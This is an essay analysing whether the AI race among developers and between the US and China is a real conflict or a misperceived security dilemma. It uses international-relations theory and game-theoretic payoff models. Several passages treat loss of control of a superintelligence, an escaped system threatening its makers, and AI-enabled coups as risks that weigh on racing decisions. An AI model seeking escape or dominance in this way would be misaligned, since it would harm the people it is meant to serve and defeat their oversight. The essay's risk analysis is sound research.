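# Whether AI Developers Are in a Real Race or a Misperceived One

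## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Companies, officials and scholars use the term "AI race" to describe rival developers each trying to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. The rivals include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and each government backs its own country's companies. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, while restraint means accepting a slower pace for the sake of safety or stability. The choice matters because a rival can get ahead while a developer spends time on testing and safeguards.

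Suppose the managers of two AI developers, A and B, each say they would like more time for safety work but can't take it because the other company won't wait. Both may be sincere, but an outsider who knows only this could explain the companies' hurry in two ways. A may want the lead for its own sake and be ready to press on even if B stopped. B is then right to keep up, and talk of mutual restraint only gives A a head start. Or the companies might both be glad to slow down, but each has mistaken the other's fear for ambition. In that case, every data centre A builds to protect itself convinces B that A was never going to wait.

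Ambition and fear in A call for opposite responses from B. If A is ambitious, B should keep pace and make any attempt at dominance look hopeless. If A is frightened, that firmness will frighten it more, and B would do better to offer reassurance. Someone who chooses a response before working out A's motive has a roughly even chance of making things worse.

### The test

The two explanations differ on whether either side would still race if it were sure the other would not. If at least one side would, their interests conflict, and the case is one of real incompatibility. If each side would hold back when sure of the other, but wrongly believes the other would race anyway, the case is one of misperceived threat.

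Whether a race is real or misperceived depends on what each developer would do if it didn't fear the other, and conduct alone rarely shows this. Suppose company A expects company B to race, and B does. A's forecast was correct, but B may have raced only because it expected A to. If A made a mistake, it was about what B would have done without its fears, which neither company can observe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis met the same difficulty with the superpowers. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) argues that the same hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss, and that if behaviour could reveal which, governments would presumably notice their predicament and deal with it. Jervis directed historians to the archives instead. Most of the equivalent records for a live rivalry between AI developers are closed.

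Some historical cases clearly pass the test. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Misperceptions were common on both sides, but Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that they did not drive the two countries to war, because Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it. If Japan had been certain that the United States would hold back, it would still have advanced, and the advance would have been easier.

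The word "sure" in the test sets a high standard, and it has to cover the future. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to stay content. A rival that is plainly willing to pause this year, but may have new management or a new government next year, gives a weaker assurance than the test requires.

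### The security dilemma

The idea that sides with no hostile aims can still frighten each other into conflict took its modern form around 1950. The German-born scholar John Herz named it the security dilemma that year, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about the same time. Butterfield thought it came from fear and human sinfulness and was behind all war, while Herz thought it came from the absence of any authority above states and did not think it explained every war. Jervis agreed with Herz on both points. He defined a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

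In private life, people can usually make themselves safer without threatening others. As Jervis remarks, a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The Germans knew that their own colonies and trade were vulnerable to it. British ministers correctly saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but tended to overlook that their own fleet looked the same to the Germans.

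In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser identifies two conditions in Jervis's argument that determine how severe the dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. With AI, the two look hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its owner plans to run in it.

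People who do not see the dilemma make it worse. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would show that the Soviets were planning aggression. Similarly, an executive who thinks it obvious that his own company is hurrying only for the sake of safety will be inclined to take a competitor's alarm as a sign of bad intentions.

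### Spirals and deterrence

*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes two models of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, two sides that mainly want security fear each other. Each relies on threats, which confirm the other's fear, and both neglect chances of agreement, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, an aggressor doubts that the defenders will fight and takes their offers of compromise as evidence of weakness, so the remedy is firmness. Jervis contrasts the worry that aggressors will underestimate the defenders' resolve with the worry that each side will overestimate the other's hostility, in passages that Domsalla copied into the study notes *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*.

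MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching hand-out *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* sets out the steps in each model. In the spiral model, one state punishes another and expects better behaviour. The other state becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse, so the first concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds to it. In the deterrence model, one state makes concessions and expects better behaviour. The other infers that threats work, makes new demands, and then ignores the first state when it finally gives a serious warning. The deterrence model therefore requires a mistake by each state, while the spiral model requires one only by the state that punishes.

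Jervis wrote of "deterrence", not a "deterrence model", and the added word has caused some confusion. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that deterrence theory in general makes few assumptions about the adversary, whereas the deterrence model assumes an adversary that is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and knows that the defender wants only to keep what it has. That last assumption is a strong one to make about AI, since it would mean, for instance, that the Chinese government privately accepts that American AI programmes pose no threat to it.

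Each model describes some real cases, but neither is correct in general. Jervis holds that their supporters disagree less about theory than about what particular states intend. A person who says that the AI race is a spiral is therefore making a claim about what certain companies and governments want, and has to defend that claim.

A visible spiral of escalation does not establish that claim either. Britain and France escalated step by step into the Seven Years' War, and the historian Patrice Higonnet concluded that nobody had wanted it. Geoffrey Blainey answered that mastery of North America was at stake from the start, and that the early moves were small only because each side thought it could win with little effort. Rising hostility may create a conflict or reveal one that already existed. Both readings fit equally well when one government restricts chip sales and the other retaliates,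 or when two companies keep outbidding each other for computing power.

### Security seekers and expansionists

Both models depend on a distinction between two kinds of actor. A security seeker, as Glaser, Andrew Kydd and others use the term, wants only to be safe, while an expansionist wants to gain at the other's expense. In AI, the extreme expansionist would be a developer or government seeking a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals.

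Glaser prefers the words "greedy" and "not greedy" because a state with no desire to expand may still attack to protect itself. He also argues that the spiral and deterrence models both overlook an important case, the state that is both greedy and insecure. A company could easily be both, eager to own the market and terrified of being driven out of it. Firmness toward such a rival may restrain its ambition but also make it more afraid.

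Whether a motive looks offensive or defensive also depends on how far back one traces it. Khrushchev at first seemed to have put missiles in Cuba to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later scholarship suggested that he wanted to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But Jervis asks why Khrushchev cared so much about Berlin, and the answer is largely defensive again, because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. Similarly, an AI company may want the lead to earn money, the money to pay for research, and the research to keep someone less careful from getting there first. An analyst will call the company an expansionist or a security seeker depending on where in this chain they stop. This is one reason to prefer the test question to a label, since it concerns what the rival would do and leaves its underlying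 motives open.

Randall Schweller raised a sharper objection in 1996. States that all knew one another to want only security would be safe, and states that knew the others were greedy would be in danger, but neither group would face a security dilemma. Fear therefore requires at least a suspected expansionist, and anyone who explains a race by fear needs to say whom the parties suspect and why. I don't think defenders of the security dilemma can simply dismiss this objection, but the point about successors partly answers it, since the suspect may be a future leader of a state or company that is harmless today. The objection also shows that if real expansionists sometimes appear, some suspicion is reasonable, even when it falls on the wrong party.

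There are also security seekers whom nobody can reassure. If each of two states feels safe only with a larger army than the other's, no arrangement can make both feel safe, even if both want only safety. Jervis calls the broader class of such cases a "deep" security dilemma and warns that conciliating such a state is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. A developer that feels safe only when it is ahead is in the same position. It would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint, so by the test their conflict is real, even if its motives are defensive.

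### Racing without a mistake

The definitions don't cover a possible case in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but both race even though neither has misjudged anything.

Suppose that the best reading of the evidence available to A puts a 30 per cent chance on B being an expansionist, and that B reaches the same figure for A. If falling behind an expansionist would be ruinous, that chance is enough to make both race. If both are in fact security seekers, neither made a mistake in reasoning. Of ten rivals who looked like this, three would have been dangerous, and each company happened to face one of the other seven. Jervis argues that if a leader judges another country to be probably aggressive, and it later proves not to have been, that does not show the judgement was wrong. Nor does being right show that a judgement was better founded. Robert Vansittart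 of the British Foreign Office was right about Hitler's Germany very early, but it is unclear that he had better evidence or better reasoning than colleagues who were wrong. His own explanation was that he knew the Germans better.

The worse it would be to hold back while a rival races, the less suspicion it takes to justify racing. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. An advocate whom Jervis quotes disagreed: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb. Similarly, someone who expects a short lead in AI to become permanent will want to race on a much weaker suspicion than someone who expects the laggard to catch up within months.

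Such races are a recognised kind of spiral. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one in which a state knowingly takes security measures that also threaten the other side. Correcting people's biases will not end such a race, because bias did not start it. The parties need information they lack, or an arrangement that makes a wrong guess less harmful.

### Three rivalries under one word

"The AI race" usually runs together three contests, and the test can give a different answer in each.

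Companies within one country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, compete for customers, investors, staff and standing. The security dilemma arises between states because no authority above them can enforce a bargain, but these companies' own government could impose the same limits on all of them, even if it chooses not to. Companies in different countries, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, have no common regulator. Neither has an army, though, and each depends on what its government allows it to buy, sell and publish. The governments of the United States and China are closest to the setting Jervis described, because survival and military power are at stake and neither government answers to a higher authority. They differ from his cases in that private firms build most of the leading systems, so either government would have to slow its companies in order to slow down, and would rely largely on them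 to speed up.

A finding about one contest does not carry over to the others, so anyone who claims "we must hurry because they will" needs to say who "they" are. Suppose the US and Chinese governments would each gladly accept a slower pace if sure the other would too. Two American companies might still race at full speed because each is worried mainly about the other, not China. Or the two companies might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but both fear a third company in Hangzhou. A company facing new rules at home also has an obvious motive to cite a foreign rival, even when it sets its timetable to keep up with a domestic one.

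### What each error costs

For a developer that has to decide, there are two ways the rival might be and two things the developer might believe about it.

| | The developer believes the rival would race regardless | The developer believes the rival would hold back if sure |
|---|---|---|
| In truth the rival would race regardless (real incompatibility) | Correct. The developer keeps pace and pays for a race that it could not have avoided. | Error. The developer restrains, and the rival pulls ahead, perhaps for good. |
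| In truth the rival would hold back if sure, and so would the developer (no real incompatibility) | Error. Both race, both cut short their safety work, and both lose an agreement that they wanted. If the belief was unreasonable, this is misperceived threat. | Correct. Joint restraint is within reach, provided that each can show the other that it is keeping to it. |

The classic case of mistaken trust is British policy in the 1930s. British leaders believed Hitler had only limited grievances, partly because of what they had concluded about the origins of the First World War. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe. Learning about the security dilemma therefore makes a person more prone to mistaken trust.

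Wrongly suspecting a rival can do more harm than it seems. Richard Perle, an American defence official, once argued that the United States should arm whenever it was in doubt about Soviet intentions: if the Russians were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Jervis cites this as an example of leaders assuming that others will see their peaceful motives and so will not feel threatened. Perle's argument leaves out how the weapons affect the other side's fears. The same argument for AI, "when in doubt, accelerate", also leaves out the danger of deploying systems that nobody has had time to test.

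Whether it is worse to miss a real race or to imagine a false one depends on how long a lead would last and how dangerous hasty development is. People who argue about the race often disagree about those two things without saying so. Jervis advises governments that cannot resolve their doubts to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumption about the other side is wrong. He adds that neither decision-makers nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

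### Signals and the weight of evidence

Governments have sometimes tried to learn another government's intentions by asking. Shortly after the Second World War, the United States asked Stalin what he wanted, and the British had often discussed asking Hitler. But a liar can give the same answer as an honest man. Even eavesdropping would not solve this problem, because a government that knew the other was listening could stage its conversations.

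A costly signal is an action that a hostile actor would have to give up too much to fake. A company sends one when it lets outside inspectors count its chips and check what is running on them, because it gives up the secrecy it would need to rush into the lead. Announcing a pause while waiting for chips to arrive is a weak signal because the company gives up almost nothing.

The likelihood ratio measures such differences by dividing the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expansionist rival would build a huge data centre with a probability of 90 per cent and a frightened security seeker with a probability of 80 per cent. The ratio is 1.125, so an observer who began at even odds should now put the probability that the rival is an expansionist at about 53 per cent. The data centre is very weak evidence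 of the rival's motives, despite its size. Now suppose that a security seeker would agree to inspections 40 per cent of the time and an expansionist 10 per cent. If the rival agrees, the ratio is 4 in favour of the security seeker, and an observer who began at even odds should put the probability that the rival is a security seeker at 80 per cent.

Jervis wrote, in a passage that Domsalla records, that anyone arguing about policy towards an adversary should ask what behaviour they would accept as evidence against their own view. By the rules of probability, if a build-up is evidence of hostility, the absence of one must be at least slight evidence against it. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, saw threatening motives in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s, which was consistent only if he was prepared to find an increase in Soviet arms reassuring.

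## Working out what each side would prefer

When two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, each faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. A developer that knew its rival would hold back would still race if it preferred racing alone to both holding back.

### Three games

The table gives invented payoffs for one side, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. The other side has the same preferences.

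| Game | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In deadlock, at least one side prefers a joint race to joint restraint. That side would reject an agreement to slow down even if an inspector could enforce the terms perfectly, so the incompatibility is real.

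In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Strictly, this also counts as real incompatibility, because either side would race even if it knew its rival was holding back. Unlike in deadlock, the two sides share an interest in a deal and lack only a way to enforce it. A penalty of 2 for racing against a restrained rival would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 and turn the contest into an assurance game. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition, describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer. The weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries.

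In the assurance game, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. If both race anyway, it is because each doubts that the other will hold back, and mutual trust would be enough to stop them from racing.

People who argue that an AI race is unavoidable usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument as the claim that if we don't build it, "they" will, and that would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Both camps agree that joint restraint is better than a joint race, but they disagree about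 whether a side would do even better by racing alone.

### The trust that restraint requires

In the assurance game, let p be the probability that one side assigns to the other showing restraint. If that side shows restraint, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4p. If it races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

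Suppose both sides want joint restraint, but each puts the chance that the other will restrain at 0.6. Restraint then has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race. Each gets 2 when it could have had 4, and the other's racing seems to confirm its doubts. If both estimates had been 0.7, both sides would have restrained, with the same preferences.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is larger than 4p, the expected payoff of restraint, for every possible value of p. Even a side that is certain its rival will restrain gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining, so more trust would not give it a reason to restrain.

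The threshold is the loss from restraining when the rival races, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from restraining when the rival also restrains. In the assurance game, the loss is 2 (a payoff of 0 instead of 2) and the gain is 1 (4 instead of 3), so the threshold is 2/3. Raising the payoff for restraining alone lowers the threshold. If a side that was left behind could catch up quickly, so that restraining alone was worth 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. Two sides that each put the chance of the other restraining at 0.6 would then both restrain, even though neither had learned anything new about the other.

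Katzke and Futerman think that cooperation requires only modest trust. They assign a payoff of 10 to joint restraint and 1 to a joint race, and their argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. Compared with racing, a side that restrains gains 8 if the other also restrains and loses 1 if the other races, so restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other will restrain is above one in nine. They conclude that methods of checking compliance could make cooperation possible even if they are far from perfect.

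But another example in the same paper has a much higher threshold. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) if it builds one. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the danger of war, which would make restraint easier to justify. Still, the gap between the two thresholds, 11 per cent and 90 per cent, shows how little anyone can conclude about verification before settling the payoffs.

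### A decisive strategic advantage

The usual reason for thinking that a side would rather race while the other holds back than have both hold back is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such an advantage in 2014 as the means to achieve "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In an essay that year, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

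Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind such claims. AGI would automate most or all labour, and many AGI systems working together would speed up research and economic growth. The resulting economic and technological superiority would then lead to military superiority. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace, could turn even a short lead into a vast one. A country's security would therefore depend on whether it built AGI first, and it should try harder to do so if a rival is already trying.

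This premise affects security seekers and expansionists differently. A security seeker fears losing. If restraining alone means lasting subjection, the payoff for doing so in the assurance game might fall from 0 to −10. Each side would then need to be at least 12/13 (about 92 per cent) confident that its rival would restrain, up from 2/3. Both would still prefer mutual restraint, but few rivals could give each other that much assurance.

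An expansionist wants dominance itself. If it values dominance at 10, joint restraint at 4 and subjection at 0, it will prefer a joint race to joint restraint when it thinks it has more than a 40 per cent chance of winning. Two evenly matched rivals can both think so without either being overconfident, and the result is deadlock. If a joint race also has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster no better than subjection, the expansionist needs more than a 50 per cent chance of winning when disaster does not strike, and at most one of the two can be right to think it has that.

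Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring dominance. AI capability may rise through many small steps, and a developer at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The leader would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, and a well-resourced state could steal the leader's model. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means resistance to the most determined state attackers. A state that expected to lose permanently could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

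Military strength also depends on having large numbers of drones and other equipment, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast even a very clever AI could get them built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could open up a huge lead before anyone had time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance requires someone to keep control of the leading systems, and that a hurried explosion makes loss of control more likely. This is a good reason to fear winning the race, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will win, since it does not show that the leader would probably lose control. They concede that AI might help companies secure their systems, and they call none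 of their points conclusive.

I think these replies make a decisive advantage less likely without making it safe to ignore. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 because hurried development is so dangerous, and then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful. Racing alone and joint restraint now have equal payoffs, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than restraint on these payoffs, and it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so even the slightest doubt about the rival favours racing. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but this problem comes from the order of the payoffs.

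Their case for restraint rests instead on each side's influence on the other. A developer that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can also deter its rival or negotiate agreements. They do not say whether a developer should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what, because they think no actor is certain to.

### The dangers that the case for racing implies

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that anyone who believes this should be very frightened of a race.

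One danger of seeking a decisive advantage is war, because such an advantage would have to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, hoping that a limited strike would not bring full retaliation. The leader could avoid that risk if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the rival would not be racing and the leader would have no need to hurry. Secrecy might also work, but a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a close contest in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

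They also expect a greater risk of losing control. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped their control. The advantage would probably be decisive only if capabilities rose extremely fast, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Fast progress would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the system.

Even if the winner kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect liberal democracy from a foreign autocracy might still lose it to its own leaders.

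These dangers reduce the payoffs of racing, so each side needs less trust in the other to choose restraint. If the joint race in the worked assurance game is worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because a side that trusts wrongly loses less. If a joint race were worse than restraining alone, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. The physicist Arthur Compton ranked the outcomes this way when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He considered slavery under the Nazis preferable to a chance of ending mankind.

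The argument assumes that the racing states seek survival and security, not expansion, and that they understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman can fairly assume this when answering advocates of racing who say their own side is acting defensively. But an expansionist state that values dominance for its own sake could accept all these dangers for a chance at winning, and so could a government that was very confident it could control whatever it built. The argument gives two well-informed security seekers strong reasons to prefer joint restraint if they believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot establish that the governments in Washington and Beijing are both security seekers. As Katzke and Futerman point out, it also doesn't apply to a country that merely wants a general technological lead.

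### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care a developer will take while racing. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

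A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

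s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ.

Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) obtain it as a special case of a more general model.

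They also note that enmity can be high for two reasons. The sides may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be dangerous whoever won. Believing that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore raises enmity even between sides that bear each other no ill will.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity can differ between teams, a leader that misjudges its rival could take unnecessary risks. In an example invented for this report, a leader is ahead by Δ = 0.1 and believes that the follower's enmity is 0.5. It chooses safety of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and so accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. But the follower's enmity is actually 0.1, so the leader could have chosen safety of 0.1/0.1, or 1, and run no risk, because the follower would have let it win.

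The leader also would not discover its mistake. At a safety level of 0.2, the follower has no reason to overtake and holds back whether its enmity is 0.1 or 0.5, so the leader can attribute that restraint to its own haste.

The opposite mistake is less dangerous for the world in this example. Suppose the leader chooses full safety because it thinks the follower's enmity is 0.1 when it is really 0.5. The follower can then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9. If the leader does not respond, it loses the race, and everyone faces a disaster risk of about 10 per cent instead of 80. But if the leader's own enmity is 1, losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

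### When disclosing capabilities raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about each other's progress often does not make rivals calmer. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

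| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | No risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, though few real developers know so little. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, making capabilities public raises the risk in the top row and lowers it in the bottom one. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the next team is close behind, however strong both are. As the possible range of capability widens, it becomes much rarer for every team to be weak but only somewhat rarer for two strong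 teams to be close, so disclosure ends up doing more harm than good.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead allow for luck, and call how strongly performance affects who wins the decisiveness of the race. In a highly decisive race, the smallest lead is enough to win. They find that public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when decisiveness is high. As decisiveness falls, two sides that know they are close both raise their safety quickly, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. Sides that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In the simulation they plot, with high enmity, public information becomes safer below a decisiveness of about 6, on a scale where 0 means that performance has no effect on who wins.

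Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they had turned to secrecy and were skipping checks. A government that believes victory in AI is near and depends on effort could do the same, whether or not it is right.

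Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with historical races. After Sputnik's public launch in 1957 showed that the contest was close, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the race to build intercontinental missiles, Soviet boasts hid the country's true strength, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue from this that honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning it was far ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a large and visible gap calms a race. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations and did not measure the risk in each, so the cases give the model little independent support.

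The size of the gap may also affect rivals differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one will avoid a risky technology unless it catches up.

In the simplest version of both models, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own, as several AI developers might. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious and the race becomes more dangerous.

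### When a pause serves self-interest

Both of these models treat a disaster as no worse than a rival's complete victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be worse. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, each state loses C, which may be greater than 1. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and technological uncertainty, σ. The higher σ is, the less reliably capability predicts who will win.

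If the states are equally capable, the prize is winner-takes-all (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time. The paper's formulas then give these payoffs for the four outcomes.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
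| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The contest changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when C rises above about 1.6. At C = 3, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains itself is at least 48 per cent. When C is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if it knew that the other was racing. So people may disagree about which game this is because they disagree about how much worse losing control would be than losing the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the contest could create conditions for cooperation.

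Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the technology is less predictable. With W = 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, and it also lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding on decisiveness. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, however, a joint pause would be stable only at a C of about 2.9 or more. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are subject to significant uncertainty.

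A gap in capability makes a joint pause harder to sustain. With a lead of 0.2 and the original settings, the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it will join a pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause and the weaker state prefers to race, and neither has misunderstood the other. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. By the test, the two states' preferences are really incompatible, even though both may fear the same disaster.

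The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Leonard Dung also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not fully independent. Roussel and colleagues admit that a single choice between two states is a simplification. A real race would involve repeated decisions, more countries, and politicians who face elections long before any superintelligence arrives.

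They also argue that perceptions of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one item on their list, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Also, a government that grows more worried about losing control may become more convinced that the winner will dominate, and the increase in W could cancel the effect of the increase in C.

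The model treats C as a fact that both states share. Misperceived threat can be represented by letting each state misjudge the other's view of C. Suppose that each state puts C at 3 but believes that the other puts it at 1. Each then expects the other to race whatever it does itself. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing is worth −0.03 and restraint −0.19, so both race. If each had been sure that the other would pause, both would have paused and received 0.50.

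## Judging what governments want

To avoid racing by mistake, each government needs evidence about what the other wants. The United States and China both publish a great deal about AI, but a government would write much of it whether it was racing or not.

### Rating a piece of evidence

To judge whether a government is racing, an analyst can ask whether a restrained government would have said or done the same thing, and how easy it would be to fake. Funding universities and calling AI a strategic technology are weak evidence because both make sense for economic growth alone, so a restrained government would be about as likely to do them as a racing one. A speech about cooperation is equally weak evidence, because a government can easily give one without meaning it.

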